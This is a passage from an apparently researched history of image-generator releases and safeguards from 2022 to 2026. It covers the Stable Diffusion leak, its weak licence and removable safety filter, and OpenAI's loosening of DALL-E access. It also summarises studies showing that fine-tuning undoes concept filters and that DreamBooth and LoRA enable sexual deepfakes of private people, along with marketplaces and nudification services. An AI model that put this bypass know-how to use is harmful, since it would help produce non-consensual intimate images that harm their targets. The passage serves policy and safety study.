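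Solaiman's count of twelve days also leads to 17 August if it begins with the hosted test on Discord and that test started around 5 August. Counting from 10 August, when researchers could apply to download the model, would put the leak on 22 August, the day of the public release, when there was nothing left to leak. The hosted test had started before 10 August, but the 5 August date is inferred from pictures on Twitter, so 17 August is the best estimate and not an established date.

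By 21 August, Stability AI had opened DreamStudio, a website where anyone could use the model after logging in. It charged just under $12 for about 1,000 requests, a little over a cent each. OpenAI charged $15 for 115 requests, or 13 cents each, although each returned several pictures. DreamStudio refused requests for sexual or violent images, but The Decoder reported that the downloadable version would not have these restrictions.

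Stability AI released the weights to the public on 22 August, so the leak brought access forward by only about five days. It had a larger effect on the company's plan to widen access in steps, because the company could no longer delay the release in response to what researchers found. Twelve days would have been too short for much of that research anyway. Solaiman writes that substantial work on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or even years.

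### Why the safeguards did not bind

Stable Diffusion came with a licence, a sign-up procedure and a safety filter. Each depended on the cooperation of the person using the model.

The licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, let people use, alter and redistribute the model for free, even for commercial purposes. It banned using the model to break the law, exploit or harm children, harass or defame people, spread falsehoods in order to harm others, or give medical advice. Anyone who passed on the model or an altered version had to impose the same restrictions on the next user. The restrictions did not mention sexual images of adults made without consent, though the bans on harassment and illegal use would cover many cases.

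One clause reserved the licensor's right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically. The licensor could do this on a hosted service, but not on a copy running on a disconnected home computer. To enforce the licence there, the licensor would first have to learn of a violation and identify the person responsible, then pay for a lawsuit. Solaiman doubts that such licences can control downloadable models for much the same reasons.

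It was also unclear who would sue. The licence named Rombach, Esser and other contributors as the copyright holders, but not Stability AI. Runway's later release of a new version of the model led to a takedown request on Hugging Face, which hosted the weights. In the discussion, titled *Legal issue(s)*, one user insisted that the model belonged to Stability AI.

The sign-up procedure was even weaker. Casper and colleagues write that people had to give an email address and a reason for wanting the model, and that the plan was to release it to approved applicants on 22 August. By then, anyone could find the leaked copy. Even without a leak, the procedure could not have limited access for long, because the new licence allowed every approved user to give copies to others.

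The safety filter was a separate program that examined each picture after the model had made it. If it detected explicit content, the standard script replaced the picture with a photograph of the singer Rick Astley, an old internet joke. The script also hid the text "StableDiffusionV1" in each image so that software could later identify it as machine-made. Neither feature was part of the weights, so users could run the model without them. Stability AI also advertised that the filter's settings were easy to adjust.

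The filter also had gaps when it was on. Solaiman cites tests by outside researchers who found that it blocked mainly sexual images and let violence and gore through. It still spared ordinary users from explicit pictures they had not asked for and gave companies something to build on, but it could do little to stop a person who wanted to make such pictures.

On the day of the release, Esser described the weights in his documentation as "research artifacts" and advised against building services on them without extra safety measures, but the licence published alongside it allowed people to build services without them.

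### Mostaque's case for openness

Mostaque argued that a few companies should not decide who could use image generators. He said in August that only Stability AI's 75 employees had voting rights and that the company was not controlled by "billionaires, big funds, governments" or anyone else. He called the attitude of many AI enthusiasts "paternalistic and somewhat condescending" because they did not trust society with the technology.

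Mostaque also pointed out that hosted services excluded some countries. He told Sifted that people in India, Thailand and elsewhere would all be using such tools within ten years, most likely his company's models. OpenAI replied that conditions in certain countries made it difficult or impossible to offer its services there in keeping with its mission, and that it was working to add more locations. Midjourney's ban on pictures of Xi Jinping is an example of what Mostaque objected to, because one executive in San Francisco set a rule for users everywhere.

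Within a week of the release, Willison had seen developers build a free interface for home use and a plug-in for Photoshop, and get the model running on Apple laptops. They did not need Stability AI's permission for any of these projects. One user made a crude drawing of a city under a dome in flat colours, and the model turned it into a detailed painting with the same layout. Willison had tried and failed to control composition in DALL-E with words alone.

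Willison was less comfortable with how the model was trained. The training data included work by artists and photographers who had not consented to its use, and the model threatened their livelihoods. He compared using the model to eating meat, which he did despite understanding the case against it.

Mostaque accepted that some people would abuse the model. "A percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity," he said. He expected the technology to spread whatever his company did, and he thought openness would let a large community develop countermeasures. He predicted that with hundreds of thousands of developers and eventually billions of users, the "harms will be negated".

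Little supported that prediction in August 2022. The enjoyment of millions of other users does not undo the harm to a person shown in a fake nude, and even if a community builds a better filter, users may not switch it on. Openness helps researchers who study fakes, but their tools mostly work after someone has made the image.

Hany Farid, an expert on faked images at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Stable Diffusion's release had largely defeated OpenAI's precautions. In KQED's *'The Cat Is Out of the Bag'*, an interview published that September, he said that it had "zero guardrails" and that his group had needed about an hour to get it running. He said OpenAI had been thoughtful and Google had refused to release its model at all, but "it's the lowest common denominator that matters". Stable Diffusion did have a filter, but Farid was right that it did little to constrain a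 determined user.

Farid's experience also supports part of Mostaque's argument, since open weights helped people investigating fakes as well as those making them. Farid had asked Google for access to its generator so he could study how to detect its images, and Google had turned him down. He could use Stable Diffusion immediately.

Other critics had worried before the public release that people would alter the model. ETCentric quoted a warning from TechCrunch on 18 August that publishing the model's components would let "bad actors" train it on inappropriate material. Casper and colleagues doubted that general-purpose image generators offered any basic social benefit beyond entertainment, and thought entertainment could not justify the harm to victims of sexual deepfakes. They seem to underestimate the benefits, given the tools Willison described. Their objection about who is harmed is stronger,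 because the people in fake images had no say in the release and generally got nothing from it.

### Was Stable Diffusion a copy of DALL-E 2?

Casper and colleagues called Stable Diffusion a "copycat" of DALL-E 2 and argued that a successful demonstration, such as OpenAI's preview, makes an imitation easier to fund. There is some evidence for the "copycat" label, since Stability AI's August announcement credited "insights" from DALL-E 2, along with Google's Imagen and Crowson's work.

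Stable Diffusion's design came from the latent diffusion method, not from DALL-E 2. Rombach and colleagues had published that method in December 2021, about four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion sends the caption's numbers straight to a single diffusion model, whereas DALL-E 2 first used a separate network, called the prior, to determine the picture's content.

Stable Diffusion differed from the group's 2021 text-to-image model mainly in using a text network that someone else had already trained. The researchers had trained that part of the earlier model themselves. Google's Imagen also used an existing text network, so in this respect Stable Diffusion resembled Google's system more than OpenAI's. Of OpenAI's work, it drew most on CLIP and GLIDE, which OpenAI had described publicly in 2021.

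The LAION-5B data also predated the preview, having appeared with Stability AI's support six days before OpenAI's announcement. Casper and colleagues also list Midjourney as a copycat, but it had begun its private test in early March, so OpenAI's announcement cannot have prompted the company to start.

Stable Diffusion was therefore designed independently, but it may still have arrived sooner because of DALL-E 2. Its public release came 138 days after OpenAI's announcement. Stability AI said in August that it had trained the model over the previous month, so the main training run probably began in early July, about three months after the announcement. In that time, the company could have responded to the excitement over DALL-E 2 by spending more or moving faster, but public statements from the time do not establish whether it did.

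Without DALL-E 2, a similar demonstration would probably have come soon from elsewhere. Google announced Imagen in May, less than two months after OpenAI's preview, and by July the demand for such tools was clear from Midjourney's user numbers. Google may have timed its announcement in response to OpenAI, in which case Imagen would have come later without DALL-E 2. Still, DALL-E 2 more plausibly sped things up by weeks or months than by years, because much of the method and data already existed.

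Casper and colleagues conceded that generators of offensive images were probably inevitable, but argued that even a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers time to prepare. The length of that delay depended at least as much on Stability AI as on OpenAI. OpenAI, Google and Midjourney all had strong generators by the summer of 2022, but none published the weights. Someone else could have paid $600,000 to train an open model from the same public components, but no other funder had done so by August.

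## September 2022 to July 2023: OpenAI loosens access and Stability AI tries a filtered model

By September 2022, people who disliked DALL-E 2's limits could use Midjourney or run Stable Diffusion on their own computers. Over the next ten months, OpenAI let far more people use its generator but kept most of its content rules. Stability AI became stricter for a time. It filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, so many users stayed with version 1.

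### OpenAI drops its waiting list and Google offers two demonstrations

In mid-September, OpenAI again allowed users to upload and edit photographs of real people's faces, which it had been rejecting since the summer. The company said better safeguards had made deepfakes less likely, and required users to have the consent of anyone in the picture. OpenAI had no practical way to check that consent, so the change weakened one of the main barriers to making NCII with DALL-E 2, though the filtered training data and account bans remained.

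On 28 September, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2. Users were by then making about 2 million images a day, whereas their first 3 million, in the spring, had taken six weeks. OpenAI said it had made its filters better at rejecting requests for sexual and violent images and had built new ways to detect and stop misuse. Several customers were already testing an API that let other companies build DALL-E into their own products. OpenAI opened the API to developers generally on 3 November.

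DALL-E was still stricter than its rivals. SiliconANGLE (2022) noted that it would not produce a realistic picture of President Biden. Prices stayed the same.

Google loosened access much less. In October, the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence image generators bring delight* (2022) still described Google as developing Imagen and Parti. On 2 November, Google announced that it would add Imagen to AI Test Kitchen, an app where people Google had admitted could try experimental systems. They could use Imagen to design buildings for a themed city or dress up a cartoon monster, but not as a general picture generator.

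### Better safeguards or stronger rivals?

OpenAI said it could end the waiting list because it had improved its safety systems using what it learned from real use. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders could not check it. In May, when users were a small and carefully chosen group, Jang had published the share of images flagged as possible violations. OpenAI's September announcement included no such figure for the much larger group that followed.

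Observers pointed to competition from other image generators. The Verge reported that several newer systems now matched DALL-E's speed and quality, and Axios described Stable Diffusion as similarly capable with far fewer restrictions. *What You May Have Missed #3*, a newsletter from The Algorithmic Bridge, said that most of its readers either already had access to DALL-E or were using a rival, and that DALL-E was less attractive than it had been in April. It added that DALL-E still produced good photorealistic pictures from simple descriptions, while other generators required more skill with wording.

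MIT Technology Review's *Generative AI is changing everything* reported that OpenAI took two and a half months to sign up a million users, and that DreamStudio, Stability AI's paid website, passed a million in less than half that time. OpenAI was controlling how many people it admitted, so its slower growth doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people wanted to use DALL-E. DALL-E's user numbers were still rising. OpenAI was probably losing potential users, but there is no public evidence that existing users were leaving in large numbers.

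Competition can explain only part of why OpenAI loosened access, because the company already planned to open DALL-E 2 widely. In April, before Stable Diffusion existed, Sam Altman hoped to launch a product that summer, and OpenAI invited its million users a month before Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights. Competition could have brought the last step forward, perhaps by weeks or months, and it may have made OpenAI more willing to relax its rule on faces. OpenAI still did not allow sexual images or publish DALL-E 2's weights, although rivals offered both.

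### What OpenAI's leaders wrote to each other

Evidence that OpenAI's leaders were worried about Stability AI emerged years later in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission. Heath published text messages from 2022 between Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Sutskever complained that the company was treating open source as a sideshow and "not going far enough to really hurt stability".

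Murati replied that OpenAI was missing a chance to set standards for a fast-growing group of developers. She wanted to bring its technology to as many people as possible, which would help it keep its lead and reduce competition. But she objected to rushing something out within a couple of weeks "at any cost" in response to hearing that Stability AI was about to publish a similar model. It is unclear from the messages which model she meant.

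Altman was more explicit in an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, three days after the waiting list ended. He wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on consumer hardware, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He expected this to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and to make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

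In these messages, OpenAI's leaders discussed releasing models to weaken a competitor, which they named as Stability AI. They did not mention DALL-E's waiting list, so the only evidence linking Stable Diffusion to the September opening is still the timing and the leaders' general attitude toward competition. Altman's proposal shows that OpenAI took Stability AI seriously, but the company did not publish the weights of a new general-purpose language model until August 2025, almost three years later.

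### From DALL-E 2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months after it opened DALL-E to everyone, and this time there was no waiting list. Two books by journalists, based partly on interviews with staff, describe the decisions inside the company.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), summarised on Pedro Doria's wiki, describes DALL-E 2 as a rehearsal for consumer products. Until then, OpenAI had reached most users through other companies' software, and an image generator let it test dealing with the public directly. In Hao's account, the launch also revived an old dispute. Product staff argued that OpenAI had to deploy its models to learn about their harms and to stay relevant. Safety staff answered that a company that believed its technology might endanger civilization could not behave like a normal start-up.

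The safety staff were at a disadvantage in this argument because they often had to justify delay by citing harms that had not happened yet, while their colleagues could point to user growth, revenue and competitive wins. Murati settled on a compromise, releasing DALL-E 2 as a "low-key research preview". Under that label, OpenAI could impose restrictions and still benefit from the public's excitement.

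Altman remembered less disagreement. He told MIT Technology Review it had been very clear that DALL-E was the product. "There was no debate," he said. "We never even had a meeting about it." He may have meant only the choice of what to build. If he also meant the release, his account conflicts with Hao's and with reports from April 2022 that OpenAI's researchers wanted to investigate the risks before any launch. An anonymous member of the model's safety-testing team told Wired that the company seemed to be releasing it to show it off, although there was "so much room for harm right now". Parmy Olson quotes the remark in the "Hello, ChatGPT" chapter of *Supremacy* (2024).

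Hao and Olson both say that OpenAI hurried the launch of ChatGPT because of rumours that Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, was preparing a chatbot. OpenAI had been working towards GPT-4 and a fuller assistant, but its leaders decided to release the existing GPT-3.5 model with a chat interface first. Managers told staff in early November that the launch was a few weeks away, and about a dozen people worked on it. Some employees were uncomfortable with the speed because nobody knew how the public might misuse such a fluent system.

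Altman argued that hundreds of employees had already tested ChatGPT and that people needed time to get used to AI before more powerful models arrived. OpenAI's leadership again called the release a low-key research preview. More than a million people used ChatGPT in its first week, ten times the highest guess in an office betting pool.

Anthropic was therefore the competitor that hurried ChatGPT's release, and Stable Diffusion plays no direct part in the decision in either account. DALL-E's influence is easier to see in how OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company used the same modest label and the same argument about learning from real users, but it opened access from the start, which had taken almost six months with DALL-E. DALL-E had been producing millions of images a day for the public without a visible disaster. That must have made a cautious start harder to defend, though this is an inference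 from the sequence of events.

### Washington's first reaction

In September 2022, Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, wrote to the president's National Security Advisor and the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asking them to act against what she called the "unsafe release" of Stable Diffusion. In the letter, available on Vote Smart, she urged them to use any powers they had, including export controls, and to tell her office what further powers they might need.

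Eshoo wrote that people had already posted generated photographs of violently beaten Asian women in chat rooms, and that several 4chan threads were devoted to pornography made with the model, some of it showing real people. She thought users had probably also made sexual images of real people under 18, but wrote that the number was unknowable because people ran the model on their own computers.

She also quoted a message from Mostaque to the model's test users on Discord. He wrote that anyone who wanted to make sexual or offensive pictures should "make it on your own GPUs when the model is released", and said which graphics cards would work. Stability AI was keeping such pictures off its own service while expecting people to make them elsewhere. Eshoo's claim that the company took "no discernable steps" before release is overstated, since it had run a hosted test and included a licence and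 a safety filter. She was right that users could easily get around the filter.

Eshoo supported wider access to AI and praised Stability AI's aim of spreading it. She compared AI models to nuclear materials, which people can use to generate energy or commit atrocities, and noted that the government already controlled exports of other technical data with both civilian and military uses.

Export controls would have been hard to apply to Stable Diffusion. Stability AI was a British company, and it said the research group at LMU Munich had released version 1.0. The files were already on computers around the world. Controls might have affected later models from American developers, but none on image generators followed.

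Ryan Khurana, chief of staff at the generative AI company WOMBO.ai, replied to Eshoo in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). He argued that every general-purpose tool has bad uses, and that the law should punish the person who misuses one instead of restricting the tool in advance. He said that nobody holds Photoshop's makers responsible for what people do with it, and that the American constitution protects much offensive speech. He also pointed out that developers had built many new products on Stability AI's filtered API in less than two months, and that others had used the open code to recreate many of DALL-E 2's features at much lower cost. The same technology, he added, could help detect illegal images.

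Khurana worked for a company that stood to gain from cheap open models, but the products he mentioned were real. His proposal to punish misuse afterwards is weaker for fake sexual images because, like the model's licence, it depends on finding someone who used the model privately at home, and a prosecution comes after the picture has spread. The comparison with Photoshop leaves out how much less skill and time the new tools required.

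On 18 October, Eshoo sent the same two offices a second letter, this time about AI and biological threats. DataGuidance, a legal news service, reported that she referred back to Stable Diffusion, then less than two months old, as evidence that models released without proper safeguards can cause harm.

In her first letter, Eshoo had written that Stability AI was in talks to raise money and that companies should not profit from careless releases. On 17 October, the company announced that it had raised $101 million in a round led by the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed Venture Partners. The press reported that it was worth about $1 billion. Mostaque had said in August that big funds did not control his company, and it now had large investors to answer to. Sixteen days before the announcement, Altman had hoped to make it harder for efforts like Stability AI's to raise money.

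### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the users who stayed behind

Runway released version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion in October 2022, again without filtering sexual content from the training data. Stability AI then took sole charge of developing the series. Its first model after that was version 2.0, released in late November with weights anyone could download.

Stability AI trained the new model on attractive images from LAION-5B, after using LAION's automatic classifier to remove those that probably contained adult content. The developers of version 1 had skipped this step. Mostaque explained that an open model should not be able to draw both children and sexual scenes, because users could combine the two. Removing either subject would in theory prevent this, and Stability AI removed the sexual images. The release came two months after Eshoo's letter and five weeks after the funding round. Political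 pressure or investors may have influenced the decision, but Mostaque's explanation is the only documented one.

Stability AI also replaced version 1's text encoder, which came from OpenAI's CLIP and was trained on OpenAI's private data. Version 2 used OpenCLIP, an open equivalent trained on LAION's public data. The two encoders had learned different associations, so a name or phrase that worked well in version 1 could have little effect in version 2.

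Users noticed within hours that the model was worse at producing nudity, depicting celebrities and imitating particular artists, and many assumed that Stability AI had deliberately removed all three. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, attributed the loss of nudity to the filter and the weaker imitation of artists to the new way of encoding text.

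Kamachee and colleagues collected complaints from Reddit. One user wrote that people had "abandoned" version 2.0 because it could not generate sexual content, and another called it "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW [sexual or otherwise explicit] content". These are a few selected posts, but they show that at least some users cared about both the filter and the encoder.

In December, Stability AI published version 2.1, which it had trained further with a much looser filter. The original filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, and the new one kept more of them. OpenAI's filters for DALL-E 2 had similarly removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. Version 2.1 did not win back the users who preferred version 1.

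Users of version 1 had no need to switch, and Stability AI could not remove it from their computers. The company also did not control the official downloads, since the Munich group and Runway maintained the pages for versions 1.0 and 1.5.

Users who stayed with version 1 could also keep using the growing stock of interfaces, training methods and model variants that developers had spent three months building for it. Many variants were small add-on files that depended on the internal dimensions of the original network. They did not work with version 2, whose text encoder produced longer lists of numbers. Users who switched to the safer model therefore had to give up familiar prompts and add-ons as well as sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues argue more generally that the first widely available systems set users' expectations and developers' priorities, so early safety choices have lasting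 effects.

In July 2023, Stability AI released SDXL, a larger model that made sharper pictures. Its technical report contains no details about sexual content in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the company appears to have resumed training on such material after the backlash. They infer this mainly from how people used the model, and Stability AI's documents neither confirm it nor rule it out.

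### What the variant counts show

Kamachee and colleagues compared the three generations using Civitai, the most popular site for sharing model variants tuned for sexual content. They compared the number of variants with and without a sexual tag, and searched the site's pictures for the words "nsfw", "nude" and "naked".

| Model | Sexually tagged variants | Sexual variants per non-sexual variant | Non-sexual variants implied by the ratio | Picture search results |
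|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 76,000 | over 179,000 |
| Version 2 | 186 | 0.20 | about 900 | 128 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 28,000 | over 300,000 |

Version 1 had about 200 times as many sexual variants as version 2, and SDXL had about 100 times as many as version 2. Kamachee and colleagues see a strong association between filtering the training data and less sexual use, but they acknowledge that changes to the models' design or the community's preferences may also have contributed.

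Much of the difference arose because people did not adapt version 2 much for any purpose. Dividing the number of sexual variants by the ratio gives an estimate of the other variants, and version 2 had about 80 times fewer of those as well. If version 2 had attracted the same small amount of interest but with version 1's mix of variants, it would have had about 450 sexual ones. It had 186, or about 60% fewer, which is still a substantial drop but far smaller than the drop in the raw totals.

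Adjusting for popularity in this way may understate the filter's effect, because the filter was one reason the model was unpopular. Some people who wanted sexual images stopped using the model for their other projects too. Others left because their prompts no longer worked or because the pictures of people looked worse. The counts cannot be used to separate these groups, because Stability AI introduced the filter and the new text encoder in the same release.

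SDXL does not separate them either, because it was a bigger and better model and also combined a newer open text encoder with version 1's original CLIP encoder, which may have made prompts work more as users expected. It does rule out the simple explanation that version 2 failed because it could not use version 1's add-on files. SDXL, released eight months later, could not use them either, yet people made tens of thousands of variants for it. Users were willing to leave version 1 for a model that was clearly better and did not seem to restrict them. Nobody has tested whether they would have moved to a clearly better model that was filtered.

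The counts are also an imperfect measure of abuse. Most sexual variants need not depict a real person, and a variant on Civitai may have one user or thousands. One picture can appear under several of the three search words, and the largest totals are unknown because the site limits each search to 100,000 results. Above all, the figures measure how people used each model separately, and someone who rejected version 2 could make the same picture with version 1. The filter clearly reduced the sexual use of version 2, but there is no evidence that people made fewer sexual images overall because of it.

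### Can users put back what a filter took out?

Filtering also has to withstand people who deliberately try to undo it. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) notes that later tests got explicit pictures out of Stable Diffusion 2 despite its filter. The paper then examines removing images of children instead, the opposite of Stability AI's choice. Child-safety organisations recommend this for any training data that includes adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

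For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers studied a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. A model trained on few images of children but many of people with glasses should have difficulty combining the two. They trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets and asked human raters whether the generated images showed a child wearing glasses.

The filtering was incomplete. The researchers compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in images and captions, and the best found 94%. In a dataset of billions of images, the missed 6% would be millions of pictures.

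To measure how much protection this gave, they estimated how many attempts a user would need. If *r* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, then:

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a filter lowers *r* from 50% to 20%, a user who wants a 95% chance of success needs 14 attempts instead of 5. The extra attempts take little time because a generator makes pictures quickly. In the experiments, the filtered models needed at most 12 attempts to produce the stand-in with high probability. Filtering did still change the pictures, and the children in them looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models.

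Further training removed most of the remaining protection. After the researchers fine-tuned a filtered model on pictures of children, it needed about as many attempts as the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning could restore the concept even when the original filter had been perfect. The researchers concluded that current methods of filtering out children give limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight models. They suggest that adapting a secure open-weight model for abuse should cost about as much as training a new model from scratch, and filtered models fall far short of that standard.

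The filter also had side effects. Models trained without most images of children were worse at drawing playgrounds, and they were less likely to show young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

These results do not transfer directly to Stable Diffusion 2. Creţu and colleagues removed children from their training data, whereas Stability AI removed sexual content. Children look enough like adults that a model may more easily learn to draw them from pictures of adults. Glasses are also a simple addition to a picture, and may be easier to combine with children than sexual content would be. The training sets were much smaller than Stability AI's, and the main experiments reused text encoders that other developers had trained on unfiltered data. The result on fine-tuning is more likely to hold generally, and it agrees with Mullis's earlier retraining of the small GLIDE model to draw people.

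Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can restore any filtered model's ability to generate sexual content, but they still think filtering is worthwhile. Many people who make NCII are teenagers with few technical skills, and even a modest obstacle may stop some of them. Kamachee and colleagues compare filtering to removing links to pirated works from search results, which one study found raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find copies.

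The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Creţu and colleagues measured what a capable person could do, while Kamachee and colleagues measured what a large community did. Neither group could observe a world in which every good open model was filtered. Few people retrained version 2 for sexual content, but version 1 was an easier option. Without it, some would have had a much stronger reason to retrain version 2, and only one of them would have needed to succeed and publish the result for everyone else to download. The filter's effect would then have depended on whether sites agreed to host the retrained model.

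Researchers are also trying to make the retraining harder. Kamachee and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Abdalla and colleagues that suppresses sexual content in a finished model. The treated models resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images and could still learn harmless subjects. This makes retraining harder than filtering alone does. But version 1's original training took more than a million steps, so 2,500 is far below the standard that Creţu and colleagues propose.

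## Late 2022 to 2026: sexual images of real people made without consent

Stable Diffusion version 1 could draw nudes from the start, but it could draw real people well only if their photographs were common on the web. Early sexual fakes made with it therefore mostly showed celebrities, as Kamachee and colleagues report. Over the following year, other developers built tools that let users target private people, and then tools that required no technical skill.

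### From famous faces to anyone's

The first of these tools, a fine-tuning method called DreamBooth, appeared in September 2022, within weeks of the model's release. It let a user teach the model a new face from three to five photographs by linking the face to an unusual word. Including that word in a later description produced a picture of the person in whatever scene the user chose. People could use DreamBooth to make portraits of themselves, but a few pictures from someone's social media account were now also enough to make sexual images of them. Users of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney could not do this because they did not have the weights.

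Fine-tuning a whole model produces a new file of several gigabytes for each person. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which researchers had published in 2021, made the file far smaller. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

new weights = original weights + B × A

The weights in one layer of a network form a grid of numbers, and B and A are two narrow grids whose product is a grid of the same size. A 1,000 by 1,000 layer has a million weights. If B is 1,000 by 10 and A is 10 by 1,000, training adjusts only 20,000 numbers, 2% as many. The user saves B and A as an add-on file, and anyone with the same base model can load it.

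With LoRA, one user who had photographs of a person and some skill could publish a file that let thousands of others generate images of that person without training anything. Many of them found such files on Civitai, which opened in November 2022 and had about 3 million registered users two years later. Volunteers also wrote graphical interfaces and ready-made workflows, so users no longer had to type commands.

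Other methods repainted part of a photograph of the target. One clothed photograph could be enough, and nobody checked which photographs people used on their home computers. Nudification services then offered this through websites, so their customers didn't need a model, a graphics card or any knowledge of how either worked.

### Counting the model variants

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured how many model variants of real people were publicly available. They studied names, tags, descriptions, download counts and other metadata from Civitai and Hugging Face. For ethical reasons, they did not generate any images.

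They began with every variant on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 times each. Four in five were LoRA files. The earliest dated from November 2022, and users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

A small group uploaded many of these variants. Of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded any, one was responsible for 975, while about half had shared only one. Tips to the uploaders totaled roughly $1,500, so money from the site cannot have been the main motive for most of them.

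Of the 100 most downloaded variants, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Most of the women were actors or musicians, but the "Celebrity" tag also covered much less famous people. More than 1,000 variants had a tag referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Some uploaders wrote that they had used as few as 20 photographs, and according to a tutorial, training took about 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

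Hawkins and colleagues then searched both sites for variants with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. Flux is an open-weight image generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. The researchers dropped rarely downloaded files and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Depicting an identifiable person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
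| Name indicates a sexual purpose | 411 (4%) | 208 (5%) |

Of the variants that depicted an identifiable person, 96% depicted women. None of the descriptions mentioned that the person had consented.

Uploads of "Celebrity" variants jumped the month Flux came out. Hawkins and colleagues think the new model was responsible because it made better pictures and was cheap to adapt, and the timing supports them. By December 2024, 44% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. The gap between 7% and 29% is weaker evidence. The name search missed most variants of real people on Civitai, finding fewer than 1,900 when the "Celebrity" tag alone covered more than 34,000. Uploaders may also have put "Flux" in file names more often simply because the model was new and older add-ons did not work with it.

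It is harder to tell how many of the variants people used for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants "sexy", but only 0.2% "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw". Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to leave such tags off. Some hinted at a sexual purpose anyway, and one wrote that the training set consisted of explicit pictures. But some users surely wanted a film star in a harmless scene, so not all 34,439 should be counted as tools for making NCII.

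One download can lead to thousands of images or none, so download counts don't show how many images people made either. The study also could not include variants that people kept private or traded in closed groups, which probably covered more private individuals than the public variants did. Civitai banned variants of real people in May 2025, after the researchers had collected their data.

### Makers, customers and requests

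Some people who could not make a variant or an image themselves paid someone else to do it. Civitai let users post paid requests called bounties. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of them from October 2023 to January 2025. Nearly half were for sexual or otherwise adult content, at an average of $6 each. Most bounties were for LoRA files, which the buyer could reuse and pass on.

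Only 323 of the bounties asked for a real person, and 24 of those were openly sexual. Women were the target about nine times as often as men. These numbers are low partly because the site's rules discouraged explicit requests. In four cases, the requester claimed the person was themselves or their spouse, which other users could not check.

The trade has also reached Fiverr, an ordinary freelance market where people sell services such as logo design. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-made sexual content there. About 83% of the offers included features for making deepfakes, and some sellers would train a custom sexual model for the buyer. Three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025.

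Not everyone who makes AI sexual content makes non-consensual intimate images. For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 makers recruited from communities with rules against non-consensual content. Many described uses that involved no real person, including writing erotic fiction, exploring their gender and making disability-themed art. Several first became interested when a commercial service's safety filter blocked them.

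Three of the 28 interviewees disclosed making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of people they knew, celebrities or strangers. Their stated motives were sexual gratification, boredom, status in the community and payment. Some thought they had done no harm. One of the three was paid to test AI systems' safeguards. Three people are too few to estimate how common the behaviour is, and others in the sample had good reason not to mention it. The interviews show that skilled members of these communities taught newcomers, so methods developed for lawful content were also available to people who wanted to abuse someone.

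Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a 4chan board where users post a photograph and ask others to turn it into a sexual image. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 sexual images and videos made with AI. Private people were the targets in 55.8% of these and in three-quarters of the 16,876 requests. Other users fulfilled at least 23% of the requests. A fifth of the material came from 61 named accounts. Some of these makers accepted only private people as targets, or favoured requesters who gave the woman's name and their relationship to her.

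Earlier studies had put the share of private targets at 4.7%, and Cui and colleagues see a large shift away from celebrities. Part of the difference arises because the main marketplace in the earlier work allowed only celebrities as targets, whereas the 4chan board had no such rule. The AI classifier that Cui and colleagues used to separate celebrities from private people was also imperfect, correctly labeling 88 of 100 test images. Even allowing for its errors, private people made up a large share of the targets.

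### Nudification services

Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found that 34 nudification providers received more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Spam links to such services had increased by over 2,000% since the start of that year, according to Kamachee and colleagues' summary of the research. Visitors are not necessarily customers, and someone who visited several sites may have been counted more than once. Still, the audience was far larger than that of the undressing apps of the 2010s. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that one of those apps had more than 95,000 active users.

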